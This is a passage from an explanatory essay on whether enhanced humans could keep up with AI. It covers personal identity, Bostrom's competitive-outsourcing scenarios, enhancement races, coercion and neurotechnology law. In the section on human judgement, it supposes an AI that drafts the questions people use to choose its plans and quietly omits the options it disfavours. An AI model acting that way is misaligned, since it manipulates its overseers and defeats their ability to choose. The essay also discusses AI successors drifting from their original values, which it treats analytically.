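A superintelligence might solve these problems quickly, but enhancement would then arrive after the system it was supposed to keep up with.

Governments could also slow AI down, which would help human enhancement a great deal if the delay were long enough. Some proposals envisage a delay of a decade. In that time, cursor implants would become slightly more than three times as fast if they kept improving at their past pace, and children born from embryos selected today would not yet be adults. A delay of two or three decades, which would itself be a form of protection, would leave time for some of those children to become highly able adults, and perhaps for the development of the gene therapy that Merge Labs needs.

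The best reply is that influence may depend more on good judgement than on speed. A judge can rule on a patent without being an inventor, and ten bits per second is plenty for such decisions. Zheng and Meister open with the game Twenty Questions, in which 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one item among about a million. A person who gave an AI 20 such answers a day could in principle choose among a million plans for it to follow.

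But someone has to choose the questions. An AI that wrote them could leave out the options it didn't favour, and a person who could not understand the plans would never notice. People can sometimes manage this problem, as they did with the Riemann proof. A computer checked its 17 million lines, so mathematicians only had to make sure that the short statement at the end was the one they cared about. This worked because they can state the Riemann hypothesis exactly in Lean, which no one can do for "a fair society".

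Tools that explain an AI's plans, rival AI systems that criticise those plans, and better education might help people ask the right questions without surgery. Enhancement could also help if it made people wiser or harder to fool, even if they thought no faster. A gain of 5 or 10 IQ points across a whole population would not narrow the speed gap with AI, but it might produce many more people able to spot a bad argument. Those people would still need the legal power to act on what they noticed.

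## Whether what people value would survive the change

Even if people could change fast enough to keep up with AI, the change might not preserve what they value. A person gains nothing from an implant if somebody else wakes up after the operation, and humanity gains little if its powerful descendants no longer enjoy anything or care about one another. Philosophers have argued for centuries about what it takes for a single person to survive. The danger that a whole population will lose what it values is less familiar, because it comes from competition and could arise even if every individual survived every change.

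### Would the person survive?

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that a person who merges with AI could cease to exist. People who look forward to merging often assume that a person is a pattern, like a program the brain runs, and survives wherever the pattern continues. Schneider objects that a pattern can continue in two places at once. Suppose a clinic scans your brain and starts up a copy that has your memories and believes it is you. You are still sitting in the clinic, and if the clinic then kills you, it is hard to see how your death could turn the copy into you.

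A gradual merge with implants looks safer because it makes no copy, but that doesn't prove you would survive it. Suppose surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. You notice nothing. They replace another, and continue until none of the original neurons is left. No single replacement seems to kill you, because losing one neuron doesn't kill anybody. But all of them together might, just as losing one hair doesn't make anybody bald but losing enough hairs does.

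The philosopher David Chalmers uses a similar case to argue that you would at least stay conscious. If your experience faded as chips replaced your neurons, you would still insist that colours looked as bright as ever, because the chips would produce the same speech as the neurons. Chalmers finds it implausible that you could think clearly and yet be completely wrong about your own experience. Schneider thinks nobody yet knows whether chips can support consciousness. She suggests testing this with medical implants, by replacing a part of the brain involved in conscious experience and asking patients whether they notice anything missing.

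In a real merge, unlike in this thought experiment, each step would be meant to change how the person thinks, because nobody would pay for a chip that did only what their neurons already did. A person could therefore survive every step and still end up with very different memories, interests and loyalties.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers adapters some help, because Parfit denies that identity is what matters. He imagines that surgeons put each half of his brain into a different body, and that both people wake up with his memories and character. They are two people, so they can't both be him, and neither has a better claim than the other, so strictly speaking he has not survived. But if only one half had woken up, he would have counted it as survival, and it would be odd if the other half waking up too meant that he had died. Parfit concludes that people should care about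 the continuity of their memories, intentions and character, whether or not it preserves their identity.

If Parfit is right, people considering a merge need not worry about whether the result will strictly be them. But the psychological connections he thinks matter come in degrees. A merge that preserved a tenth of someone's memories and concerns would preserve little of what matters, even if the law still treated the result as the same person. Ordinary ageing also weakens these connections over decades, but a merge might weaken them as much in a year.

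### Agar's case against radical enhancement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts modest enhancement but argues in *Humanity's End* (2010) against radical enhancement, which would raise abilities far beyond anything now possible for humans. He thinks much of what people value is valuable to them because they are human. If a mother came to think a million times faster than her children, waiting for one of them to finish a short sentence might feel like waiting more than a month. She would still exist, but it is hard to imagine her enjoying the conversation.

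An enhanced person might be delighted with her new life. Agar doesn't think her delight would settle whether the change was good, because the enhancement also changes the standards by which she judges her life. In the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, aliens replace people in their sleep, and people are perfectly content once replaced, but the others are still right to fight to stay awake.

One reply to Agar is that growing up changes people's standards too. A ten-year-old who loves building dens might be appalled by an adult life of mortgages and wine, but hardly anyone thinks she should refuse to grow up. Agar can answer that children usually want to become adults, and that adults still understand why dens are fun. So his argument may work only against changes that leave a person unable to understand what she cared about before.

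People could try to build that condition into the process. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) suggests a "safety pact", in which you give people you trust the power to reverse a change if they believe it has altered you in a way you would not have approved of beforehand. An upload could appoint a copy of its earlier self to do this. The pact is a good answer to Agar when there is time for the checks, but the overseer falls further behind the person being changed with every improvement. Someone changing to keep up with rivals would also be tempted to skip the checks, so Agar's objection is strongest against changes people make under competitive pressure.

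### Minds that outsource themselves

Most of Bostrom's paper is about that pressure. He argues that the fact that evolution produced minds, language and reason is weak evidence that it will go on producing good things, because nobody could have observed a failure. Even if life died out on 99.9% of planets before intelligence evolved, everyone able to consider the question would live on one of the remaining planets.

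He then describes two ways in which evolution could keep producing more intelligent and complex things while destroying everything people care about. In one, uploads make many copies of themselves, and engineers learn to split minds into modules and connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more, so standards spread. An upload that needs to do accounts finds it cheaper to rent an arithmetic module than to know arithmetic. Later it rents a module for language, and finally one that reads its goals and makes its personal decisions for it.

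Some uploads would prefer to do their own thinking. Bostrom compares them to hobbyists who knit their own cardigans, and expects more efficient rivals to displace them. Eventually the world might contain vast networks of modules doing brilliant work, with nobody conscious in them. Bostrom considers this a disaster because there would be great wealth and "nobody there to benefit from it". He does not object to minds being made of silicon.

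Bostrom admits that the most efficient arrangement might resemble a whole human mind. A mathematics module might have to fit so closely with a language module that separating them would be useless. But human minds evolved to suit neurons inside a skull, and the best design would probably change once engineers could copy modules at will and send large amounts of data between them.

In *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), Kaj Sotala suggests why this has not already happened. Sotala lists things people cannot do but that technology may soon allow, including becoming Bostrom's mindless outsourcers. On this view, people have kept their inner lives partly because they had no way to trade them for anything.

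Sotala also mentions Spiegelman's monsters. In the 1960s, the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a virus's genetic material, RNA, in a test tube with raw materials and the enzyme that copies it. The RNA no longer had to get into a cell or help make the enzyme, as it does in nature, and shorter strands copied faster. After 74 rounds, most of the original sequence had gone. Sotala uses these shortened strands, the monsters, as a warning about AI that sheds its respect for human life and property, but they illustrate outsourcing at least as well, since they lost the abilities that their surroundings replaced.

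### All work and no enjoyment

In Bostrom's other scenario, everyone stays conscious but life loses most of what makes it worth living. People enjoy jokes, music, friendship, sport and food because these tastes suited their ancestors' circumstances. In future, the minds that succeed might do nothing but dull, intense work on "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

People in rich countries have more leisure than their great-grandparents did, which makes this seem far-fetched, but Bostrom answers that the present is unusual. Economies have grown faster than populations for two centuries because children take about 15 years to mature and few people try to have as many descendants as possible. If they did, men would queue up at sperm banks. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and Bostrom thinks their numbers might double in days. Suppose, for illustration, that they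 double every week while the economy doubles every four weeks. After 12 weeks, 4,096 times as many minds share eight times as much income, so the average mind has 1/512 of what it had before. No guaranteed income could survive this without a limit on copying. Once income barely pays for the computer that a mind runs on, a mind that takes an afternoon off may not be able to pay to keep running that evening.

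Enjoyment might survive if it were useful. A peacock's tail is a burden, but it shows peahens that its owner is fit enough to carry it, and human wit and dancing may signal fitness too. Bostrom doubts that this will preserve them. Uploads that copy themselves have no mates to impress, and an auditor could inspect a mind directly instead of inferring its quality from its wit. Showing off can also be worthless in itself, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying huge amounts of their own property.

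Engineers might instead design minds that love drudgery. In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), reposted as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), Bostrom warns readers not to judge such a life by how they would feel if they had to work constantly and never saw their families. How people feel at work today is a somewhat better guide. One critic of the 2004 paper is not very worried, because minds that enjoyed their work could keep most of what the critic values. That is a fair reply to the fear of suffering, but a world of blissful accountants who cared only about accounts would still have lost friendship, music and curiosity, which many people would want to keep even if they were sure of being happy without them.

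### Dying out or dwindling

Bostrom distinguishes two senses of being outcompeted. Conscious, pleasure-loving minds, which he calls eudaemonic agents, might gradually lose all their resources and die out. Or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in the same numbers, while their share of the world's population and wealth keeps shrinking.

Suppose conscious minds and their unconscious rivals start with equal wealth. The conscious minds spend some of their income on enjoying themselves, so their wealth grows by 1% a year while their rivals' grows by 2%. After 500 years the conscious minds are about 145 times as rich as when they started, but they own less than 1% of the total wealth. They would be extremely comfortable, but they would have failed the test of relevance despite having changed a great deal.

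Bostrom considers even the milder outcome a disaster, because the rivals would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. He also doubts that a shrinking minority could indefinitely stop much more powerful neighbours from taking its property. But the distinction matters for the third path, because if changed humans only dwindle, the people who changed still get long and pleasant lives, which is much better than extinction.

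The same critic replies that society might not have to stop every unwanted mind. Most laws reduce crime to a tolerable level without ending it, and governments could wait until unconscious minds made up 1% of the population before suppressing them. Whether this works depends on how large an advantage unconscious minds have. Suppose they start as one in a million and a new generation appears every week. If they leave 1% more copies in each generation than everyone else, they need about 930 generations, or 18 years, to reach 1%. If they leave twice as many copies as everyone else, they need about 13 generations, or three months.

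This plan is sensible when a loss happens in one visible step, such as switching off consciousness, but less useful when the loss comes in tiny pieces. Someone might give up a millionth of what they care about to double the rest, then accept the same bargain repeatedly without ever reaching a point at which the police should step in. Enforcement would also need inspectors who could examine almost any software and tell which minds were conscious, and nobody can do that now.

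### Why Bostrom turns to a singleton

Bostrom argues against trying to protect what people value from competition by keeping the wrong kinds of mind from appearing. He grants that this would work against copying errors, because an upload could check that each copy is identical before running it. But new kinds of mind can also come from learning, enhancement, ideas, and combining modules in untried ways. Stopping all of these would require a society in which nobody could experiment or improve, which he thinks undesirable in itself. It would also be too late, because some people alive today would gladly upload, copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

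Bostrom therefore prefers to change what society rewards. Governments could tax outsourcing and subsidise the kinds of minds people value. Outsourcing would still happen where it brought the greatest returns, and governments could raise the tax until conscious minds could compete. He does not want to eliminate every unconscious system, since many would be harmless or useful, and robots without feelings might increase the wealth available to everyone else.

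Private spending might not be enough to achieve this. A million people might hope that conscious beings exist in the distant future, but each would know that their contribution made no difference, so nobody would pay. The wealthy and powerful unconscious minds might also steal from the others or influence the laws. Some people who value enjoyment today could come to value it less, or have descendants who do.

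Bostrom argues that only a singleton, which would have no rivals, could run such a policy for long. A country that taxed its most productive systems would grow more slowly than one that didn't, so selection would act on countries instead of minds. A government that foresaw this might drop the tax before any rival overtook it. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship, a lasting alliance of great powers, or a moral code with provisions for its own enforcement. He thinks it could leave most of daily life alone.

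He claims only that nobody has good grounds to rule out either scenario, not that either is likely. He also warns that a singleton could make an oppressive government global and permanent. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on why such a government might last. Its rulers would have no freer country to envy or fall behind, so they could safely let the whole world stagnate.

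### Can patient people keep their values?

A patient mind can care about enjoyment without being at a disadvantage, contrary to what Bostrom's argument assumes. Someone who wants a galaxy full of happy communities can save, expand and defend territory as hard as someone who wants only to expand, then use the resources to build those communities once the competition is over. Remembering that purpose barely slows expansion. A probe sent to settle other stars would already carry an enormous library, and a few more instructions might slow it by a trillionth, leaving it a hundredth of a light year behind after 10 billion light years.

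Joe Carlsmith discusses this idea in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), using Paul Christiano's name for it, the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that people with good values can copy whatever strategy works for anyone else. Carlsmith also separates the people who do the work from the values that direct it. Parents can hire a security guard to protect their children without being good at fighting. Similarly, Carlsmith expects biological humans to become hopelessly uncompetitive as workers, but thinks human values might still compete if very capable AI worked on their behalf.

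The patient strategy works only if agents can pass on their values easily and reliably. Humans do this badly, since children disagree with their parents and a charity's staff slowly reshape its purpose. Assadi points out that AI could do much better. It doesn't have to age or die, error-correcting codes could preserve its goals exactly, and its owners could restore an earlier version if the goals drifted.

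These methods preserve an existing system. Competition might instead reward whoever builds the most capable successor, perhaps with a design so new that nobody can easily tell what it values. Suppose a careful lineage of AI uses 2% of its resources in every generation to check that its successor keeps its values, and a careless lineage skips the check. After 100 generations, the careful lineage has about 13% as much as a careless one that started with the same resources. If each check is 99% reliable, the chance that the original values have survived all 100 handovers is only 37%. If the check used only 0.01% of resources and were almost perfectly reliable, the problem would almost disappear. The dispute therefore depends largely on how many resources the check would use and how reliable it would be, which nobody knows.

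Carlsmith gives other reasons why good values might be a handicap. A rival may be willing to lie or steal, may not have to protect frail biological humans, or may do terrible things because it never stops to think about them. The most worrying rivals are those that want growth for its own sake. They might burn up most of a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, which would be a waste to anyone who wanted to use the first galaxy for something else. Both sides in an ordinary arms race can gain from a treaty because they would rather have fewer weapons, but a rival that likes growing has no such reason to sign. The danger would be smaller if settlers could easily defend what they already held.

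A more hopeful view is that competition itself produces good values. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, observes that plankton compete fiercely, yet no single super-plankton has taken over, because other species specialise against any that becomes very common. Human affection, fairness and anger at cheats also evolved under competition, since groups that cooperate can defeat individuals who don't. Societies of AI might develop similar values for the same reason.

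According to Millidge, this requires agents to have roughly equal power, gain from trading with one another, and remember who cheated. They must also be unable to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them, so that they rely on general rules such as "do not steal". Commenters on the talk objected that AI systems could be loyal and fair to one another without treating humans the same way, and without any of them being conscious. One commenter said that companies also have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world containing only companies would be dead.

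The requirement of equal power is a serious problem for unaltered humans. Millidge's proposed solution is a version of the third path, in which people would use better brain-computer interfaces to join the society of AI minds and become worth cooperating with. That is a better reason for merging than raw speed, but the interfaces would have to give people nearly equal power, and present implants fall far short of that.

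The patient strategy poses a problem for people who want humans to change. If AI can carry human values faithfully for thousands of generations, unaltered people could let it compete on their behalf. But if values can't survive repeated redesign, people who keep redesigning themselves may lose theirs too. Adapters can still argue that altered humans would be safer carriers than AI because they start out with human values. That gives altered humans a real advantage at first, but it shrinks with each change they make.

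### The tension for the third path

Humans may have gone through a forced adaptation once before. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers tended to win fights over territory with hunter-gatherers, who had to move away, die or start farming. Assadi notes that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they replaced, and that most people would probably not have chosen the change. Those who took up farming kept their land but lost much of the way of life they might have hoped to protect by staying on it.

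An adaptation to AI could go the same way. Competition would drive people to change, then keep selecting among them, favouring those who gave up whatever made them less competitive. If Bostrom is right, only worldwide coordination could prevent this. But a world that could tax and inspect every mind on Earth could probably also limit AI and protect people who had not changed. Adaptation would then seem either dangerous or unnecessary. Hanson, who thinks values have always drifted under competition, might accept the danger, but most people who recommend adaptation hope to preserve some of what people value.

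The tension falls short of a contradiction because some kinds of coordination are much easier than others. Suppose an unconscious system produces 100 units of work, an altered but conscious human produces 90, and an unaltered human produces one. A 10% tax on the unconscious system would let the altered human compete with it, but the unaltered human would need a 99% tax. Governments might enforce the lower tax everywhere, while the higher one would give everybody an enormous incentive to cheat. In that world, only people who adapted could keep a real place in the economy.

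Coordination might also slow the change without stopping it. Suppose conscious minds hold 99% of the world's wealth, but the wealth of their unconscious rivals grows 10% faster each year. The rivals would catch up in about 48 years. If a weak global agreement reduced this growth advantage to 1%, they would need about 460 years. The delay would be poor protection for anyone who cares about the distant future, but it would give people many generations to adapt carefully, use safety pacts, and discover which changes they regretted.

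So a third path worth taking is possible only if coordination can offset a small disadvantage but not a large one, and if the disadvantage stays small. If AI kept improving, altered humans might produce 90 units to its 100 one year and 90 to its 1,000 a few years later. They would then need a tax of 91% or another round of changes.

Protection may also need less coordination than this comparison suggests. Unaltered people don't have to compete for work to live well, and in a rich enough world a very small tax could support them. They might even keep some influence if the law reserved certain decisions for them. But modest coordination could not easily give them the influence that comes from being useful. The tension is therefore most serious for people who recommend adaptation as a way to stay safe or comfortable, and less serious for those who want to keep contributing.

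Bostrom may also be wrong that only a singleton would do. Assadi describes three conditions, any of which might allow people to choose their future: a world government, strong cooperation among separate powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If all three are necessary to rule out before competition takes over, and competition always takes over once they are absent, then

P(competition decides) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither).

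Someone who put the three conditions at 70%, 70% and 60% would have to accept at least a 29% chance that competition decides the future, leaving aside extinction and a takeover by AI. Assadi gives no numbers, and argues only that to dismiss the possibility, a person would need to be very confident in rejecting at least one of the conditions.

Cooperation without a government sometimes works. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing by drawing lots for numbered spots, moving along one place each day, and doing the monitoring themselves. Countries have also cooperated to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments that mistrusted one another might put large deposits in escrow and forfeit them if they broke an agreement. But checking software is much harder than seeing who is in a fishing spot. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write a harmless-looking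 program for verifying nuclear disarmament that would secretly accept fake warheads, and the winner's program could be fooled by an object containing very little nuclear material.

A strong defence would remove the need to coordinate, but it would not favour people who had changed. Before ships could easily reach the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, the sea protected the hunter-gatherers there from farmers, so they kept their way of life.

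Adapters might hope to keep up with AI first and agree on limits later, when better technology has made agreements easier to enforce. But Assadi points out that competition can change what people want before they get the chance to choose. Negotiators who had spent 50 years giving up whatever slowed them down might leave friendship out of an otherwise excellent agreement because none of them missed it.

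## Whether people may be pressed into changing

Many hunter-gatherers were pushed into farming without anyone ordering them to, and people may be pushed to adapt to AI in the same way. This kind of pressure is harder to judge than an order because there may be nobody to blame for it, and it can arise even when everyone would rather stay as they are.

### A race that nobody orders

Suppose Ana and Ben compete for the same promotions, and each can buy a brain implant. If neither buys one, each has a life worth 3. If both buy one, they compete on the same terms as before but have gone through surgery and paid for it, so each gets 2. If only one does, that person gets 4 and the other gets 1.

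| | Ben refrains | Ben enhances |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ana enhances** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Ben refrains, Ana does better by enhancing, because she gets 4 instead of 3. If he enhances, she still does better by enhancing, because she gets 2 instead of 1. Ben faces the same choice, so both enhance and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by refraining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

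*Enhancement and Equality* (Bognar, 2012) describes such a race between parents who can use a gene therapy to have taller children. Tall people earn more on average, but only because other people are shorter. If every family uses the therapy, nobody gains an advantage and everyone has paid for it. Parents who realise this still can't stop, because a child of ordinary height would now be shorter than the others. The race also hurts poor families more than rich ones, because the therapy costs them the same and poor families need the money more.

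The trap can disappear if enhancement is good in itself. Suppose the implant also prevents dementia, which adds 2 points to the life of anyone who has it. If both enhance, Ana and Ben then get 4 each, up from the 3 they started with. If it added only half a point, they would get 2.5 each and still regret the race. Bognar expects resistance to disease to be mostly good in itself, while height and athletic ability mostly help people beat others. Intelligence does both. A cleverer population might also achieve things that a few clever people could not, so each person's enhancement could benefit everyone else.

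An enforceable agreement also works. Enhancing always gains Ana or Ben one point, so a fine worth more than one point would make either of them refrain. They might manage without a fine if they competed every year and could see each other's scars. Breaking the promise would gain Ana a point in the first year but lose her a point in every later year, once Ben had enhanced too. This would be much harder for millions of strangers with hidden implants.

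Both remedies assume people compete only with one another. If AI is the real competitor, people might all lose their jobs if they all refrain. Suppose this cuts the value of refraining together from 3 to 1.5. Ana and Ben would then be right to enhance, because each would get 2 instead of 1.5, and an agreement to refrain would hurt them. They might still wish somebody had limited AI instead. So whether the pressure to enhance is a trap depends partly on whether people could have kept their place by controlling AI.

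### When economic pressure is coercion

Soldiers are probably the people most likely to be directly ordered to enhance themselves. They can't simply resign, and according to The Washington Times (2024), the US military had identified brain-computer interfaces as a technology of the utmost importance. An order backed by the threat of prison is plainly coercion, but it is harder to say whether an employer's offer is.

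In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by asking whether a proposal makes someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. A robber who demands your money or your life is making a threat, because without the robber you would have had both. But the comparison can't always be with what would actually have happened. If a slave owner who beats a man every day promises to skip a beating in return for a favour, the man is better off than he expected to be, but this isn't a generous offer, because he was entitled not to be beaten at all.

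Suppose AI has made a programmer's work almost worthless, and her employer will keep her on only if she gets an implant. This is an offer if she has no claim to the job, but a threat if her contract guarantees it. A government that stopped the basic income of anyone who refused an implant would also be making a threat, at least if people were entitled to that income. Much of the disagreement about economic pressure is therefore about what people are owed when their labour is no longer needed.

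Some choices are not free even when nobody has made a threat. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti argues that a choice is involuntary if a person makes it because every alternative is unacceptable. On this view, the programmer doesn't choose freely if her only other option is hunger, even if her employer behaved well. If she could live decently without the job, she might still feel a strong pull towards the implant, but she could turn it down. Governments can therefore reduce the pressure by making refusal bearable, without banning anything, though this would do less to address the loss of influence.

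### A right to change and a right to refuse

People can also appeal to a right over their own bodies, which Sandberg (2013) calls morphological freedom. In *Morphological Freedom*, he argues that a right to live and seek happiness means little unless people are free to act, and that they aren't free if somebody else controls their bodies. Nobody may therefore stop a person from changing their body if their happiness depends on it, or change it against their will.

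Sandberg thinks the best argument for the right is that it protects people from compulsory medicine. He imagines an official in a country with public health care who notices that disability is expensive and wants to cure everyone who is disabled. Many disabled people would be glad of a cure, but others have built their lives and self-image around their bodies as they are. A ban on forced treatment would not fully protect them, because the official could still denounce them as irresponsible and a waste of public money. They also need a recognised right to have a different body.

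He expects this protection to last longer if it comes with the freedom to change. Many people now support limits on new biomedical procedures because the procedures seem strange and frightening. As the procedures become familiar, the fear will fade and so will support for the limits. But people who want to alter themselves will still have a reason to defend everyone's control over their own body.

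But this right offers little protection in a race. When Ana buys an implant, she doesn't touch Ben's body, so his morphological freedom is intact, even though she has made it much harder for him to refuse one. A ban on implants would solve his problem but violate her freedom. Sandberg's right is also purely negative, so it doesn't oblige anyone to help Ben stay as he is, though Sandberg allows that compassion might. He points out that some people always refrain from popular technologies, and expects a tolerant society to value them. That is plausible for green skin, one of his examples, but less so for changes that employers reward.

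A transfer could leave both people freer than a ban would. Suppose anyone who enhanced alone had to give the other person 1.5 points. If Ana enhanced alone, she would have 2.5 points instead of 4, less than the 3 she gets if neither enhances. Ben would have 2.5 instead of 1. Neither would have a reason to start the race, but a person who badly wanted an implant for its own sake could still buy one. Governments can't measure such losses exactly, but they could tax implants and spend the money on people who do without them.

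### The comparison with schooling

Defenders of pressure can cite reading as a precedent. In the 19th century, many governments made schooling compulsory, often against the wishes of parents who needed their children's wages. There is economic pressure to read too, since an adult who can't is now shut out of most jobs. Few people are outraged by this, because nearly everyone who learned to read is glad they did. Perhaps people will one day feel the same about brain implants. Ball's comparison of AI with writing suggests something similar.

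The comparison with literacy is a good reply to anyone who thinks pressure is always wrong. Reading is also good in itself, and it becomes more useful as more people can do it. But Canada also used schooling to try to erase Indigenous languages and cultures. From the 19th century, it sent about 150,000 Indigenous children to residential schools, for which its government apologised in 2008. Literacy alone is a poor basis for judging compulsory change because it is one of the greatest successes.

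Enhancement could also be much harder to undo than learning to read. A person can't easily unlearn reading, but can ignore books and live much as before. Surgery can scar or remove tissue, and parents who edit an embryo make a permanent choice for someone else. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, adds that people may not be able to replace an old enhancement with a better one. Doctors try to fit cochlear implants in deaf children very early because young brains adapt best to the signals. If brain implants for enhancement work the same way, an adult might be stuck with whatever implant was available in childhood.

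Unlike an implant, literacy also doesn't depend on a supplier staying in business. Sparrow imagines someone who never learned to read because an implant gave them direct access to the internet. If the manufacturer closed and the batteries ran out, they would be worse off than someone who had never had the implant. A similar problem arose around 2020, when the American company Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants, leaving more than 350 people with devices in their eyes that might be impossible to repair.

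The most serious difference concerns what people want. Later approval can help to justify schooling because educated people can judge it. An implant that changed what its users wanted might make them approve whether or not it had done them any good, which is the problem Agar raises with enhanced people's delight in their new lives. Schools also shape what children want, but less reliably. Survivors of the Canadian schools testified against them for decades, which they could do only because the schools had failed to make them approve. Sandberg sets aside deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems as a special case, but that case may matter most for people pressed into changing.

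So the success of schooling gives some support for pressing people to use tools they can put down, repair without the maker's help and still criticise, but very little for pressing them to change their motives permanently.

### Unequal lines of humanity

In *Genesis*, Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt consider a society that breeds a hereditary line of people to work better with AI, and they call this undesirable. The Washington Times reports that they warn humanity could split into several lines, "some infinitely more powerful than others", and that enhanced people might come to depend physically and mentally on a "foreign" intelligence.

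A split into separate species would take many generations, and the groups would have to stop having children together. Unequal access could divide people much sooner. Bognar gives the example of English royals, who until about 1700 lived no longer than anyone else because doctors knew little. Then the rich began to use new treatments, such as oranges against scurvy and inoculation against smallpox. By the early 1800s, royals were living 12.5 years longer than the average person. Most of the population waited many decades for the same treatments, and by then the rich had moved on to better ones.

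Sandberg is more hopeful. He observes that new technologies usually get cheaper relative to wages, and that they now spread much faster than one human generation replaces another. Bognar answers that falling prices may not be enough if new enhancements keep arriving. Suppose every enhancement soon falls to $1,000, but people need a new one every three months to keep up. That costs $4,000 a year, so a family with $2,000 a year to spend will fall behind.

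Bognar also uses a simple model to show who enhances when enhancement harms society, for example by eroding solidarity or tolerance. If neither of two people enhances, each gets ½. If only one enhances, that person gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both enhance, each gets ½ × (1 − *c*), where *c* is the social cost.

| Social cost, *c* | Who enhances | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (a net benefit) | Everyone | Each gets 1, twice as much as with no enhancement |
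| 0.5 | Everyone | Each gets ¼, half as much as with no enhancement |
| 2 | Half the population | Enhanced people gain at the expense of the rest |
| 4 | A quarter of the population | A smaller elite gains at the expense of the rest |

When *c* is above 1, people want to enhance only if the person they compete with doesn't, and the share who enhance is 1/*c*. The model doesn't determine who they will be, but Bognar expects the rich and powerful to enhance and the others to give way. High social costs would therefore produce an elite instead of a race that everyone joins. When enhancement brings large benefits, Bognar would often prefer that governments offer it through public health systems rather than restrict it, starting with people in the worst health, who have the most to gain.

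Public provision would be expensive if enhancements went out of date quickly. Sparrow assumes they might improve as fast as phones and cameras, and calls the result an "enhanced rat race". People now spend perhaps 20 or 30 years near their peak relative to others. In his scenario they would have two or three years in their early twenties before younger people with better enhancements overtook them. To prevent this, a government would have to upgrade the whole population every few years, which might be impossible for enhancements made to embryos. Sparrow thinks it could be rational to enhance yourself in such a world and also to wish nobody could. If enhancements improved slowly, the problem would be little worse than ordinary ageing.

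People who never enhanced themselves would be even further behind. Sparrow discusses the philosopher Allen Buchanan's point that people who cooperate can have a legitimate interest in excluding those who can't keep up. Adults can't enjoy a game of bridge, for example, if a small child takes one of the four seats. If enhanced people designed workplaces and public debate for themselves, they could exclude everyone else without ill will. Unenhanced people might keep the vote but find it hard to follow the debates about what they were voting on.

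### What the Amish depend on

The Amish, a Christian community of about 400,000 people in North America, show that a group can decline much of modern technology and flourish. Their numbers double roughly every 20 years, because they have large families and most of their children choose to join the church. Each congregation decides which technologies to accept by considering how they would affect family and community life, so many Amish people will ride in a neighbour's car but not own one.

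Refusing as a group helps the Amish avoid the race. An Amish farmer who bought a tractor might outproduce his neighbours, but the church could discipline him and, if he persisted, shun him. In Ana and Ben's game, that punishment is a fine of more than one point. It also puts pressure on people who want to change. Someone who values morphological freedom should worry about members who would lose their friends and family by getting an implant, as well as people who would lose their jobs by refusing one.

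The Amish also rely on outsiders. They sell them furniture and food, buy land at market prices and use modern hospitals. As pacifists, they depend on others to defend the country. The law makes exceptions for them too. Congress exempted many of them from Social Security taxes in 1965, and in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected that the court should have asked what the children wanted.

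AI could weaken several of these supports. Many Amish people have already left farming for workshops and building work because land is so expensive, and machines might undercut the workshops. Land could become much more expensive if AI companies wanted it. But a rich and tolerant society could protect such communities at very little cost, and might be glad to.

The example of the Amish supports protection more than influence. They run their own congregations, which many people would count as the kind of influence that matters most, but they have almost no say over the economy and army that surround them. They can live this way because the people who control those things let them. If everyone declined to change, some other power would have to control those things and be willing to let people live this way.

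### What the law covers

In November 2025 UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, the first global standard for devices that read or influence the nervous system. According to UNESCO, use at work must be strictly voluntary, and workers must be able to opt out at any time. Schools and parents should not use the technology to improve the performance of healthy children. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* adds that states should prohibit "any direct or indirect pressure" on people to use neurotechnology for enhancement.

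That aim is very broad. Read literally, it would cover even the indirect pressure Ana puts on Ben by getting better at her job. The Recommendation isn't legally binding, so governments can decide how far to pursue the aim.

Binding laws mostly protect data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information people can extract from it. Two years later, its supreme court ordered Emotiv, an American maker of brain-reading headsets, to delete the data of a former senator who had championed the amendment. In the United States, Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* lists Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont as the five states with neural-data laws by mid-2026. Delaware's governor signed a sixth on 2 September (Governor of Delaware, *Legislative Advisories #57*, 2026). From January 2027, companies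 there will need consent before they process neural data.

States define neural data differently. Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* explains that Connecticut's law covers only measurements of the central nervous system. A wristband that reads nerves in the arm would therefore probably fall outside it. No comprehensive federal privacy law fills such gaps. Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, notes that the Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but only case by case.

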